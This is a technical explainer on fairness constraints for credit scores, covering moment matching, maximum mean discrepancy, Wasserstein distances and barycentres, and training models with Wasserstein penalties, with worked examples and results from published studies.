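Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, object that constraints on higher moments are "extremely vulnerable to data noise". For raw scores, this is because one person with a score of 10 contributes as much to the fourth moment as 10,000 people with a score of 1.

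Scores between 0 and 1 cannot produce such outliers, but here small errors in the moments can hide large differences between the distributions. Kong and Valiant (2016), in *Spectrum Estimation from Samples*, prove that for distributions on the interval from −1 to 1

W1 ≤ C/k + C′ × 3^k × (distance between the two lists of k moments)

where C and C′ are constants. Adding moments makes the first term smaller, but it multiplies any error in the moments by a rapidly growing factor. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching* puts the accuracy needed for k useful moments at around 1/2^k. An average over n people can have an error of about 1/√n, so ignoring constants, ten moments call for about a million people and twenty for about a trillion. German Credit has 1,000.

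Xu and Strohmer therefore match only means and covariances. For a single score, their correction is

new score = m̄ + (σ̄ / σ_g) × (S − m_g)

where m_g and σ_g are the mean and standard deviation in the person's own group, and m̄ and σ̄ are the weighted averages of these quantities over the groups. Applied to the best possible predictions, it gives the smallest mean squared error of any predictor with equal group means and covariances. A matrix version works for outputs with many dimensions, where people have no single ranking and methods based on quantiles are hard to apply. Xu and Strohmer compare their choice to using linear regression instead of a more flexible model, because it is simpler and more robust but only approximates the full solution.

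Matching the mean and variance is enough if the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, because those two moments determine a normal distribution. It is also enough if the groups' distributions are shifted and stretched copies of a single shape. A score between 0 and 1 cannot be exactly normal, but a raw score can, and groups with the same distribution of raw scores still have the same distribution after the logistic function is applied. A linear model's raw scores are normal in each group if its features are jointly normal there. Matching only these two moments is thus reasonable for a linear model that uses many roughly normal measurements. It doesn't help the groups in the opening example, because m_g and σ_g are already equal there and the formula leaves every score unchanged.

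Xu and Strohmer add that, under the relaxed constraint, methods that use only means and covariances cannot distinguish the groups, such as principal component analysis and k-means clustering. This is true of principal component analysis but not of k-means, which also depends on where individual points lie. In the example, k-means with two clusters finds centres at 0.3 and 0.7 in group a and at 0.4 and 0.9 in group b.

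Matching a few moments is also enough if scores can take only a few fixed values. With five possible grades, the first four moments determine the share of people at each grade, just as the mean alone determines the share of yeses in yes-or-no decisions. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, warn that equal means can fail in regression, where the output is a number such as an insurance price.

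### Linear classifiers on a matched representation

A neural network for classification usually ends in a logistic regression. The earlier layers turn a person's features into a list of numbers Z, called a representation, and the last layer, or head, computes a weighted sum of those numbers. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) argues that with a head this simple, we can match just the first two moments.

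They begin with the characteristic function, φ(t) = E[exp(itZ)], where i is the square root of −1. It determines a distribution completely, and its derivatives at t = 0 give the moments. Their first method evaluates φ at randomly drawn values of t in each group and penalizes its distance from the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution. Their second method keeps only the first two derivatives. It pushes every coordinate of Z towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each group by adding up the penalty

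variance + mean² − 1 − log(variance)

over groups and coordinates.

According to the supporting theorem, if every coordinate of Z has the same mean in both groups, the best logistic regression for predicting the group from Z gives every coordinate a weight of zero. With all weights at zero, and an intercept that predicts group a's share p for everyone, the derivative of the loss with respect to coordinate i's weight is p × (E[Z_i] − E[Z_i | A = a]). This is zero when the means agree, and because the loss is convex, this point is the minimum.

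The paper states the theorem for one coordinate at a time, but its argument holds only if the group means are equal in every coordinate. If the first coordinate is pure noise and the second is the same noise plus the group label, the first has the same mean in every group, but subtracting it from the second gives the group label exactly.

This result is weaker than demographic parity. The lender's head is a different weighted sum of Z, chosen to predict repayment. The theorem implies only that the head's mean raw score is the same in both groups. If Z is a single number with the values in the opening example, no logistic regression can use it to guess the group, but a threshold of 0.6 still produces a gap of 30 points.

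Matching the variance of each coordinate can still leave a gap in approval rates, because the penalty ignores correlations. Suppose Z has two normal coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.5 in group a and −0.5 in group b. Their sum has variance 3 in group a and 1 in group b, so a head that approves sums above 1 approves 28% of group a and 16% of group b. If Z is jointly normal in each group and the groups have the same means and full covariance matrix, every linear head satisfies strong demographic parity.

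Sinigaglia and colleagues measured how well new classifiers could guess the group from the finished representation Z. On Adult, the two-moment method predicted income with 85.0% accuracy. A logistic regression guessed a person's sex correctly 51.7% of the time and a deep network 57.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. This difference fits the theory, since the two-moment method lets Z keep information about the group as long as a linear classifier cannot use it. If a lender approved loans based on the deep network's guess, the parity gap would be about 15 points.

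The method based on the full characteristic function was equally accurate and limited the deep network to 56.6%. The best older method in the comparison allowed 59.6%, and the others allowed between 74.5% and 85.2%. On German Credit, an attacker facing either new method did no better than always guessing the larger group, though the dataset's coding of sex is unreliable. Sinigaglia and colleagues warn that comparing characteristic functions becomes less effective when Z has many dimensions.

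### Maximum mean discrepancy

Another way to go beyond the mean is to compare the means of many functions of the score at once. Let φ(s) now be a list of features computed from a score s. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the groups' average lists:

MMD² = ‖ E[φ(S_a)] − E[φ(S_b)] ‖²

As *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) points out, the choice φ(s) = s leads back to matching means. The list φ(s) = (s, s²) adds the second moment. It can even be infinitely long, because we never have to write it down. Expanding the square leaves only products of the form k(s, t) = φ(s)·φ(t), and this function k is called the kernel:

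MMD² = E[k(S_a, S_a′)] + E[k(S_b, S_b′)] − 2 E[k(S_a, S_b)]

Here S_a′ is the score of a second person chosen independently from group a, and S_b′ is the equivalent for group b. To estimate MMD, one averages the kernel over pairs of people within each group and across the groups.

The choice of kernel determines which differences count. The polynomial kernel of degree d is (1 + st)^d, and multiplying it out gives

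MMD² = Σ C(d, j) × (difference between the j-th moments)², for j = 1 to d

where C(d, j) is the binomial coefficient. No moment above the d-th appears in the sum. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024), which compares statistical tests for checking generative models in the sciences, uses a degree-four kernel and notes that it cannot distinguish distributions that differ only beyond the fourth moment.

*Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) defines a kernel as characteristic if MMD is zero only for identical distributions. The usual example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(s − t)²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. Its features are all the powers of the score, each multiplied by a constant and the bell-shaped factor exp(−s²/2σ²). This factor shrinks extreme values, so a single outlier cannot dominate as it does in an ordinary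 fourth moment.

The opening example, with its equal means and variances, gives these values:

| Kernel | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.00014 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.0013 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.00006 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 0.66 |

The two Gaussian rows show that a characteristic kernel also needs a suitable bandwidth. With σ = 1, all scores between 0 and 1 count as similar, and MMD² is so small that sampling noise would hide it in most datasets. With σ = 0.1, the difference is obvious. A polynomial kernel has no bandwidth to tune. With any kernel, comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of people. But the number of people needed for a good estimate hardly depends on the dimension of the data, which makes MMD attractive for comparing whole representations.

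Sinigaglia and colleagues' first method is closely related to MMD, because if the values of t come from a normal distribution, the average squared difference between two characteristic functions is exactly the MMD² of a Gaussian kernel. For attributes such as age, which do not divide people into a few groups, Lee and colleagues instead penalize distance covariance, a single number that is zero only if the score and the attribute are independent. It therefore replaces the hierarchy's grid of moment constraints.

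The term "moment matching" now covers both matching a finite list of moments and comparing entire distributions. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* uses it for minimizing MMD with a kernel that covers all moments, and *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) uses it for MMD with a Gaussian kernel in reinforcement learning. In fairness research, the term can also mean a constraint on two group means. A lender therefore needs to know which moments or which kernel the penalty uses to tell whether a model with zero penalty could still approve 50% of one group and 20% of another.

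## What the Wasserstein distance between two score distributions measures

Each additional moment constraint rules out some differences between two groups' scores and permits others. The Wasserstein distance compares the groups at every quantile, and it is zero only if their distributions are identical. It comes from optimal transport, a field that began in 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a given shape with the least work. Here people's scores take the place of the earth, and the distance is the least movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

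### The cheapest transport

A transport plan specifies what share of group a moves from each score s to each score t. The starting scores must have group a's distribution, and the final scores must have group b's. Moving someone from s to t costs |s − t|^p, and the Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p = (lowest average cost of any plan)^(1/p)

For p = 1, this is the average distance people move. For p = 2, it is the square root of the mean squared distance, so a few long moves count for more.

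Finding the optimal plan can be hard when people have many features, but scores lie on a line, where keeping people in order is optimal. Suppose a plan moves one person from 0.2 to 0.9 and another from 0.6 to 0.7, so that they change places in the ranking. If they swap destinations, the total distance (p = 1) stays at 0.8, and the total squared distance (p = 2) falls from 0.50 to 0.34. Undoing such a crossing never increases the total.

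Someone at quantile u of group a therefore moves to quantile u of group b, which gives

W1 = ∫ |Q_a(u) − Q_b(u)| du

W2² = ∫ (Q_a(u) − Q_b(u))² du

with u running from 0 to 1. For two groups of equal size, we only have to sort both lists and pair them off. In the lender's example with five applicants per group, the best applicants score 0.90 and 0.70, the next best 0.80 and 0.65, and so on. The moves are 0.20, 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, so W1 is 0.16. The formulas also work for groups of different sizes, because every group has a quantile function.

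W1 has a second form, the area between the cumulative curves:

W1 = ∫ |F_a(τ) − F_b(τ)| dτ

The quantile formula adds up the horizontal distances between the curves, and this one adds up the vertical distances. Both give the same area.

### The average parity gap

Since the vertical distance between the curves is the parity gap, W1 is the gap averaged over all thresholds when scores lie between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues proved this and also showed that W1 is the expected share of group a's decisions that would change if its scores moved onto group b's with the least total movement and the lender chose a threshold uniformly at random.

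When a person's score moves from s to t, the decision about them changes only if the threshold lies between s and t. A uniformly random threshold lies there with probability |s − t|. Across the group, the expected share of changed decisions therefore equals the average distance that scores move. Under the transport plan that minimizes this distance, both equal W1.

At any threshold τ, group a's approval rate is 1 − F_a(τ) before the move and 1 − F_b(τ) after it, so every plan must move at least |F_a(τ) − F_b(τ)| of the group across τ. A plan that keeps people in order moves exactly this share, because moving one person up across τ and another down would reverse their order. The share of decisions that change at τ under this plan therefore equals the parity gap at τ, and averaging over all thresholds gives W1. For p = 1, the same argument shows that no other plan moves scores a shorter average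 distance.

In the example with five applicants per group, a threshold of 0.75 separates 0.90 from 0.70 and 0.80 from 0.65, so two of the five decisions change. This matches the 40-point parity gap.

W1 adds up absolute gaps, whereas the difference in means lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. Let P be the area between the curves where group a has the higher approval rate, and N the area where group b does. The difference in means is |P − N| and W1 is P + N, so

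W1 = |difference in means| + 2 × (the smaller of P and N)

*The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (Sauerberg, 2026) derives this identity for ages at death, where the mean is life expectancy. In 1849, life expectancy in Iceland and in England and Wales differed by only 0.02 years, but W1 was 6.20 years. Iceland had much higher mortality among infants and young children and lower mortality from mid-life onwards, and these differences almost cancelled in the mean. Such cases are unusual. In 69,188 comparisons between countries from 1990 to 2020, the gap in life expectancy averaged 3.57 years and W1 averaged 3.69.

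Sauerberg found the largest discrepancies where the means were close. This matters for fairness because a penalty on the means pushes them closer together. On ACSEmployment, for instance, Sauerberg's identity implies that advantages that offset each other made up about 88% of the distance left after the mean penalty that Han and colleagues tested.

### Means, spreads and shapes

Matching the variance as well as the mean need not bring two distributions closer. The earlier example of five people against six who all score 0.5 has equal means and a W1 of 0.16. The example with equal variances as well, where group a scores 0.3 or 0.7 and group b scores 0.4 or 0.9, has a W1 of 0.18:

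0.5 × |0.3 − 0.4| + 0.3 × |0.7 − 0.4| + 0.2 × |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.04

The three terms are the lower half of both groups, the next 30%, and the top 20%.

W2 shows more precisely what a constraint on two moments leaves out, because its square splits into three parts:

W2² = (m_a − m_b)² + (σ_a − σ_b)² + 2σ_aσ_b(1 − ρ)

Here m and σ are each group's mean and standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between the groups' quantile functions. The three terms measure differences in mean, spread and shape. Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, credit the split to Irpino and Romano and give a short proof. Each quantile function is its mean plus a remainder that averages zero, so Q_a(u) = m_a + q_a(u). Squaring Q_a − Q_b gives (m_a − m_b)², a cross term that averages zero, and (q_a − q_b)². The last part averages σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b,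 which is the sum of the second and third terms.

Equal means make the first term zero and equal variances make the second zero, but neither affects the third, the shape term. The shape term is zero if one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, as with any two normal distributions. Irpino and Verde (2011), in *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables*, note that ρ, the correlation between the two quantile functions, is then 1. Quantile functions never decrease, so ρ cannot be negative, and the shape term is at most 2σ_aσ_b.

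| Group a | Group b | W1 | W2² | Mean | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.0300 | 0 | 0.0297 | 0.0003 |
| four at 0.4, one at 0.9 | all at 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| half at 0.3, half at 0.7 | 80% at 0.4, 20% at 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 | 0.0400 |

The last two rows have the same W2 of 0.2, but the distance comes entirely from spread in the first of them and entirely from shape in the other. A variance constraint would remove the difference in spread. The five-applicant groups differ almost only in spread, so rescaling one group's scores would bring them close to the other's.

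The shape term can be large even when ρ is near 1, because it also grows with the two spreads. Comparing Iceland with England and Wales in 1849, Sauerberg reports a correlation of 0.98, but shape accounts for 54% of W2² and spread for the other 46%.

W1 is easier to interpret than W2 because it is an average parity gap. For scores between 0 and 1, W2 is at least W1 and at most the square root of W1, so if a method drives one to zero, the other also goes to zero.

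### The barycentre

To give several groups the same distribution of scores, we have to choose that distribution. A barycentre is the distribution that requires the least total transport from the groups, with each group g weighted by p_g, usually its share of the population. The W1 barycentre minimizes Σ p_g W1(group g, target), and the W2 barycentre minimizes Σ p_g W2(group g, target)².

Jiang and colleagues favour the W1 barycentre. They prove that moving every group's scores onto it minimises the expected share of decisions changed at a random threshold. At each quantile, the W1 barycentre is a weighted median of the groups' scores. If there are two groups of unequal size, the weighted median is always the larger group's score, so the barycentre is the larger group's distribution. On Adult, where men are two thirds of the data, all the men would keep their scores and the women's scores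 would move to match. If the two groups are equally large, any target that lies between them at every quantile does equally well.

The W2 barycentre is a compromise instead. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, give its quantile function as the weighted average of the groups' quantile functions. The new score of a person in group a who scored s is

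T(s) = Σ p_g Q_g(F_a(s))

We find the person's rank within their own group, look up the score at that rank in every group, and average those scores. With equal weights, both groups of five applicants then have scores of 0.80, 0.725, 0.575, 0.375 and 0.275.

The W2 barycentre keeps the overall mean. Hu and colleagues give the example of a company that makes predicted wages fair without changing its total wage bill. The W1 barycentre doesn't guarantee this, because moving the smaller group onto the larger group's distribution usually changes the mean. The W2 barycentre also determines how much exact parity increases squared error.

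The W2 barycentre of two groups' score distributions is generally different from the pooled distribution. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.3 and everyone in an equally large group scores 0.7. The barycentre puts everyone at 0.5, so people who had identical scores still do. The pooled distribution has a peak at each original score, and to give both groups that distribution, a lender would have to pick half of each group at random and move them to the other score.

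A barycentre also simplifies comparisons among many groups. Ten groups form 45 pairs, but comparing each group with the barycentre requires only ten distances. If each of those distances is at most ε, then by the triangle inequality no two groups are more than 2ε apart.

### Groups with no scores in common

Like W1, several other distances are zero only when two distributions are identical. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) point out in *Metrizing Fairness* that such distances define perfect parity the same way but give different values for how unfair an imperfect model is. Three common alternatives to W1 follow.

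- The Kolmogorov distance is the largest parity gap at any threshold.
- The total variation distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any set of scores, and equals half the area between their densities.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that a score gives about a person's group when both groups are equally likely. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance.

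All three have a maximum of 1. The table compares them with W1 for groups that share no scores.

| Group a | Group b | W1 | Kolmogorov | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| all at 0.49 | all at 0.51 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all at 0.10 | all at 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are at their maximum in every row. Han and colleagues explain why for total variation. It is also a transport cost, but it counts every move equally, however short. Moving a score from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as much as moving it from 0.10 to 0.90.

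This is a practical problem because two finite samples of scores with many decimal places rarely share any values. Even if both groups have the same underlying distribution, total variation and Jensen–Shannon between the raw samples will be close to 1. Jiang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly for this reason. One can smooth the samples into densities first, but the result then depends on the amount of smoothing, whereas W1 needs none.

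The Kolmogorov distance handles interleaved samples, as the first row shows. But it is the same in the other two rows, where all of one group's scores lie below the other's. If a training algorithm started from the last row, moving the groups closer would not reduce the Kolmogorov distance until they began to overlap.

### Small distances with large gaps

The row with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 also shows W1's main weakness. At a threshold of 0.50, the lender rejects everyone in group a and approves everyone in group b. The parity gap is 100 percentage points, but W1 is only 0.02 because the gap is zero at every threshold outside the interval from 0.49 to 0.51.

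Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, treat this behaviour as an advantage. They argue that if two groups' incomes differ by a tiny amount, a measure of inequality should be tiny too. Whether that is right for scores depends on how they are used. The difference between 0.49 and 0.51 hardly matters if the score sets an interest rate, but it determines who gets a loan if the lender uses a fixed threshold of 0.50.

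Rychener and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of utility. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest difference in expected utility between the groups for people who care only about whether they pass some threshold. W1 is the largest such difference for people whose utility changes by at most one unit per unit of score. They see no objective reason to prefer the first distance to the second, but a lender making a yes-or-no decision does have a reason to prefer the first.

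A small W1 does limit the worst gap if scores are not too concentrated. Suppose neither group's density ever exceeds M, and let G be the largest parity gap. Then

G ≤ √(M × W1)

This holds because the gap shrinks by at most M per unit of score as the threshold moves away from the point where the gap is G, so it takes a distance of at least G/M on each side to reach zero. The area between the cumulative curves therefore contains a triangle with height G and base 2G/M. Its area is G²/M, which cannot exceed W1.

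The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If group a's scores are uniform between 0.48 and 0.50 and group b's between 0.50 and 0.52, then M is 50, W1 is 0.02, and both sides of the inequality equal 1. The inequality doesn't apply to the case with everyone at 0.49 or 0.51, because those scores have no bounded density.

The bound guarantees small gaps only when W1 is very small. With M = 4, a W1 of 0.01 allows a gap of 20 points at some threshold. To guarantee gaps below 5 points, W1 must be under 0.000625. A lender who needs to limit the worst gap is better off measuring it directly.

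### Rescaled scores

Dividing every score by ten also divides W1 by ten, but the ranking stays the same, and a lender who divides the threshold by ten makes the same decisions. For the five-applicant groups, W1 would fall from 0.16 to 0.016, yet a threshold of 0.075 would still approve two people from one group and none from the other.

Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, warn that a company could deliberately rescale its scores to lower the measured disparity. It could stretch the parts of the scale where the groups hardly differ and compress the parts where they differ a lot, without improving the disadvantaged group's ranking. The problem can also arise unintentionally, because a logistic regression's raw scores and its probabilities rank people identically but give different Wasserstein distances between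 the groups.

Their remedy is to replace each score with its rank in the whole population before computing W1. This is equivalent to averaging the parity gap over thresholds drawn from people's actual scores instead of uniformly from 0 to 1. Two equally large groups, one with scores of 0.49 and the other with scores of 0.51, then have a distance of 0.5, as do any other two equally large groups whose scores don't overlap.

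The choice of thresholds can change which disparity looks worse. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset with sex among the features, and compared men's and women's scores separately among high earners and among everyone else. With uniform thresholds, the distance was 0.161 among high earners and 0.118 among everyone else. With thresholds drawn from the population's scores, it was 0.107 among high earners and 0.164 among everyone else. Most people in Adult have low scores, so the second method gives low thresholds more weight.

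Researchers disagree about whether a fairness measure should change when scores are rescaled. Han and colleagues say it should not, which rules out W1 but not the area between the densities. Miroshnikov and colleagues require that it does. The right choice depends on how the scores are used. A university that admits its 500 best-scoring applicants uses only the ranking, so the rank-based distance is the better measure. An insurer that turns scores into prices needs to know how large the differences are, which ranks don't show.

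The need for accuracy limits how far a model trained to predict probabilities can shrink its scores. Dividing by ten turns an 80% chance of repayment into 8%, which sharply increases a probability-based loss. But compressing scores mildly towards the middle increases the loss less, so anyone who reports a fall in W1 should also report the parity gaps at relevant thresholds or the rank-based distance.

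### Estimates from a sample

W1 computed from samples is too high on average. Even if two groups have the same true distribution, chance makes their sample curves differ, and W1 adds up the absolute differences, so they cannot cancel. Rychener and colleagues prove that this upward bias affects a family of distances that includes W1.

The size of the error is easy to work out when both true distributions are uniform from 0 to 1. At each threshold, the difference between the two sample approval rates has a variance of τ(1 − τ)(1/n_a + 1/n_b), where n_a and n_b are the group sizes. Treating that difference as normal and averaging its absolute value over all thresholds gives

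expected W1 ≈ 0.31 × √(1/n_a + 1/n_b)

The true distance is zero, but two groups of 100 people would show an average distance of about 4.4 points, and two groups of 10,000 would show 0.4. The size of the smaller group matters most. Splitting 1,000 people evenly gives about 2 points, while splitting them into groups of 50 and 950 gives 4.5.

Han and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimated W1 falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of people, so four times as much data halves the typical error. Their bound for the area between smoothed densities falls in proportion to 1/N^(4/5). At that rate, halving the typical error takes nearly six times as much data.

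A permutation test shows whether a measured distance is larger than chance would produce. It shuffles the group labels many times, recomputes the distance each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original. Becker and colleagues did this for two logistic regressions on the 1,000 customers in German Credit. Among good credit risks, the rank-based distance between men and women was 0.083 with sex among the features, almost entirely to women's disadvantage, and chance would produce a distance at least this large about 4% of the time. Without sex among the features, the distance was 0.048, mostly in women's favour, but chance would produce a distance at least this large about 32% of the time, so the apparent reversal may be noise.

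## Training with a Wasserstein penalty computed from sorted scores

To train with a Wasserstein penalty, we put the distance in the place of D(θ) in the in-processing objective:

L(θ) + λ W1(scores in group a, scores in group b)

Some methods use the squared distance W2² instead. Unlike an approval rate, both distances respond to small changes in the scores, so a training algorithm can use their gradients.

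### One training step

To illustrate one training step, suppose the current model gives three applicants in group a scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three in group b scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9.

1. Score everyone with the current parameters.
2. Sort the scores within each group.
3. Pair people of equal rank. The pairs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 apart, so W1 is 0.133 and W2² is 0.02.
4. Work out how the loss and the penalty would change if each score rose slightly. This is the gradient.
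5. Change the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the total.

Step 4 is simple because a tiny change in one score leaves the ranking alone, so the pairs stay the same. For a person with score s in a group of n, whose partner has score t, the derivative of the penalty is

W1: 1/n if s > t, and −1/n if s < t

W2²: 2(s − t)/n

Training moves against the derivative, so the lower score of each pair gets a push upwards and the higher one an equal push downwards.

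| Pair | Gap | Push under W1 | Push under W2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.067 |

If we could move the scores directly, a W1 step of size 0.15 would shift each score by 0.05. The outer pairs would meet, but the middle pair would still be 0.1 apart. A W2² step of size 0.75 would move each score by half the gap between it and its partner, so all three pairs would meet.

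The W1 penalty pushes two matched scores together with constant force until they meet. A large enough penalty weight λ can therefore close the gap completely, but steps of a fixed size tend to overshoot and oscillate. Under W2², the push weakens as the gap shrinks, which makes training smoother. However, if the prediction loss pulls the two scores apart with a constant force, some gap always remains, and doubling λ only halves it.

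Training, though, changes the scores only through the model's parameters. In logistic regression, the penalty's push on a person's raw score is its push on their score multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the score. Suppose the applicant with a score of 0.2 defaulted. The prediction loss, averaged over the six applicants, pushes their raw score down with a strength of 0.2/6 = 0.033, while the W1 penalty pushes it up with a strength of λ × 0.16/3 = 0.053λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.625, and with a larger λ the net push on this defaulter's score is upwards. Because all the applicants share one set of parameters, raising this score also affects everyone with similar features.

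When groups differ in size, each person carries an equal share of their own group's weight. If group a has two people and group b has three, each person in group a carries half of their group's weight and each person in group b carries a third. The lower scorer in group a is then matched two thirds to the lowest scorer in group b and one third to the middle one. Under W2², the penalty pushes each score towards the weighted average of its partners' scores. There are never more than about as many matched pairs as people, so sorting takes most of the computing time.

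### Logistic regression and a fixed target

Jiang and colleagues wanted a penalty for any number of groups, so they compare each group with the W1 barycentre instead of comparing the groups with each other. Their objective is

α L(θ) + (1 − α) β Σ W1(scores in group g, barycentre)

with the sum running over the groups. The algorithm starts from an ordinary logistic regression, recomputes the barycentre every K steps, and treats it as fixed in between.

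In the experiments, they computed the barycentre only once, at the start, so the target remained the barycentre of the uncorrected model's scores even as the model changed. They also tried only two values of α, 0.5 and 0. With α = 0, the objective has no prediction loss, and the model stays accurate only because it starts out accurate and training stops before it drifts too far. One such run on Adult, with β = 100, matched the score histograms of Black women, white women, Black men and white men to the barycentre after 10,000 steps.

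Adjusting the number of training steps can thus replace adjusting the penalty weight. When Jiang and colleagues measured a model on Bank Marketing every 100 steps, error usually rose as disparity fell, and a user could stop at an acceptable trade-off. But for their main results, they picked the settings with the smallest disparity. Those results describe very fair models and may understate how accurate a slightly less fair model could be.

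The version that does not use the group at decision time removes it from the features but keeps it in the penalty. This model can't add a constant to one group's raw scores, so it has to shift weight between features, for example away from those on which the groups differ most. On Adult this nearly eliminated the disparity, but the error rate rose from 14% to 23%, close to the error rate of rejecting everyone.

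Jiang and colleagues also prove that a small distance in the training sample implies a small true distance if every group is large enough. For scores between 0 and 1 and k groups, each group needs at least

16 k² log(2k/δ) / ε²

people for the true distance to exceed the sample distance by at most ε with probability 1 − δ. With two groups, a margin of 5 points and 95% certainty, that is about 112,000 people per group. The requirement is very cautious, since typical errors are far smaller at that size. On the other hand, the statement concerns given score distributions, whereas training searches for a model whose sample distance is small, and this search can itself exploit chance.

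### Neural networks

A neural network usually learns from mini-batches, small random subsets of the data, with one update per batch. A batch of fifty people can give a rough estimate of the prediction loss but is too small to estimate two score distributions well. Before each update, Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers Using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, therefore score the whole training set, or a large random part of it, and store each group's cumulative curve on a grid of thresholds. For each person in the batch, the algorithm finds their rank in their own group, looks up the score at that rank in the other group, and pushes the person's score towards it in proportion to the gap.

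Their formula also divides the push by the number of people from the same group in the same grid interval. The exact derivative of W2² has no such factor, as the three-pair example shows, so the approximation gives extra weight to people in sparsely populated parts of the score range.

They trained a network with three hidden layers on Adult, in batches of 50, with sex as the protected attribute. They report the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one. The four-fifths rule would require a ratio of at least 0.8.

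| Network | Accuracy | Ratio | True positive rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82% | 0.37 | 73% / 64% | 20% / 5% |
| W2² penalty | 78% | 0.68 | 85% / 83% | 25% / 20% |

The gap in true positive rates fell from 9 points to 2, and the gap in false positive rates from 15 to 5. But the penalized network approves people more often in all four categories, and its false positive rate for women is four times as high. Some of the improvement in the ratio comes from approving more people of both sexes, and the ratio still fails the four-fifths rule. A logistic regression with a W1 penalty, modelled on the method of Jiang and colleagues, reached a ratio of 0.94 in the same comparison, but its accuracy was 65%, well below that of a model that rejects everyone.

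Another experiment shows that a penalty need not reduce accuracy when the training labels are biased. Risser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. They turned a random half of the images upside down and mislabelled 65% of the upside-down sevens in the training data, but left the test labels correct. The penalty raised the true positive rate on upside-down test images from 83% to 91%, with about the same overall accuracy. It helped because the true share of high digits was the same in both groups.

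Rychener and colleagues construct a small example of the same effect. An applicant's true chance of success is 30% or 70%, depending on one feature that is unrelated to their group. The recorded outcomes are accurate for one group, but for the other they show a 40% success rate regardless of the feature. The best model for the recorded outcomes rejects everyone in the second group and mispredicts 40% of true outcomes overall. Requiring parity raises the error on recorded outcomes from 35% to 40%, but lowers the error on true outcomes from 40% to 30%. Judging whether a real dataset resembles this example requires knowledge from outside the data.

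The CelebA experiment is harder and more realistic. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, predicts whether annotators labelled a celebrity as attractive, and the groups are people labelled young and not young. Risser and colleagues could raise the ratio of positive predictions to about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy, but raising it above 0.8 greatly reduced accuracy. Training became unstable when the penalty weight exceeded 0.005. Similar weights could then produce a moderately fair and accurate network, a fair but inaccurate one, or one that was both inaccurate and clearly unfair, with a ratio near 0.3.

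They also looked at the photographs whose scores changed most under a variant of the penalty that compares prediction errors. This variant raised the scores of people with glasses or darker tans and lowered those of very pale women without glasses, by up to 0.6. Glasses are 4.7 times as common among the older celebrities in this dataset. A network given only the photograph has to correct for age through such proxies, so a young person in glasses presumably gains from the correction too.

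### Boosted trees

For tables of ordinary features such as income and employment, many companies use gradient-boosted trees. The model is a sum of small decision trees, and training adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of those before it. To fit the next tree, libraries such as LightGBM need the first and second derivatives of the objective with respect to each person's current prediction. Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, supply both for W2². For a person with score s in a group of n they are

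first derivative: 2(s − T(s))/n

second derivative: 2/n

where T(s) is the score at the same rank in the other group. The method ignores the fact that the other group's scores change in the same round.

Ties are the main difficulty, because a tree gives the same value to everyone in the same leaf. Suppose two people in group a both score 0.5 and the two people in group b score 0.4 and 0.8. If one of the tied people moves up, they are matched with the person at 0.8, and the derivative is −0.3. If they move down, they are matched with the person at 0.4, and the derivative is 0.1. W2² therefore has a kink at a tie. Shilova and colleagues use the upward derivative for everyone and note that the two derivatives converge as the dataset grows. This requires each set of tied people to become a small share of the group. In the example, the upward derivative pushes both scores towards 0.8, although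 the best shared score is 0.6.

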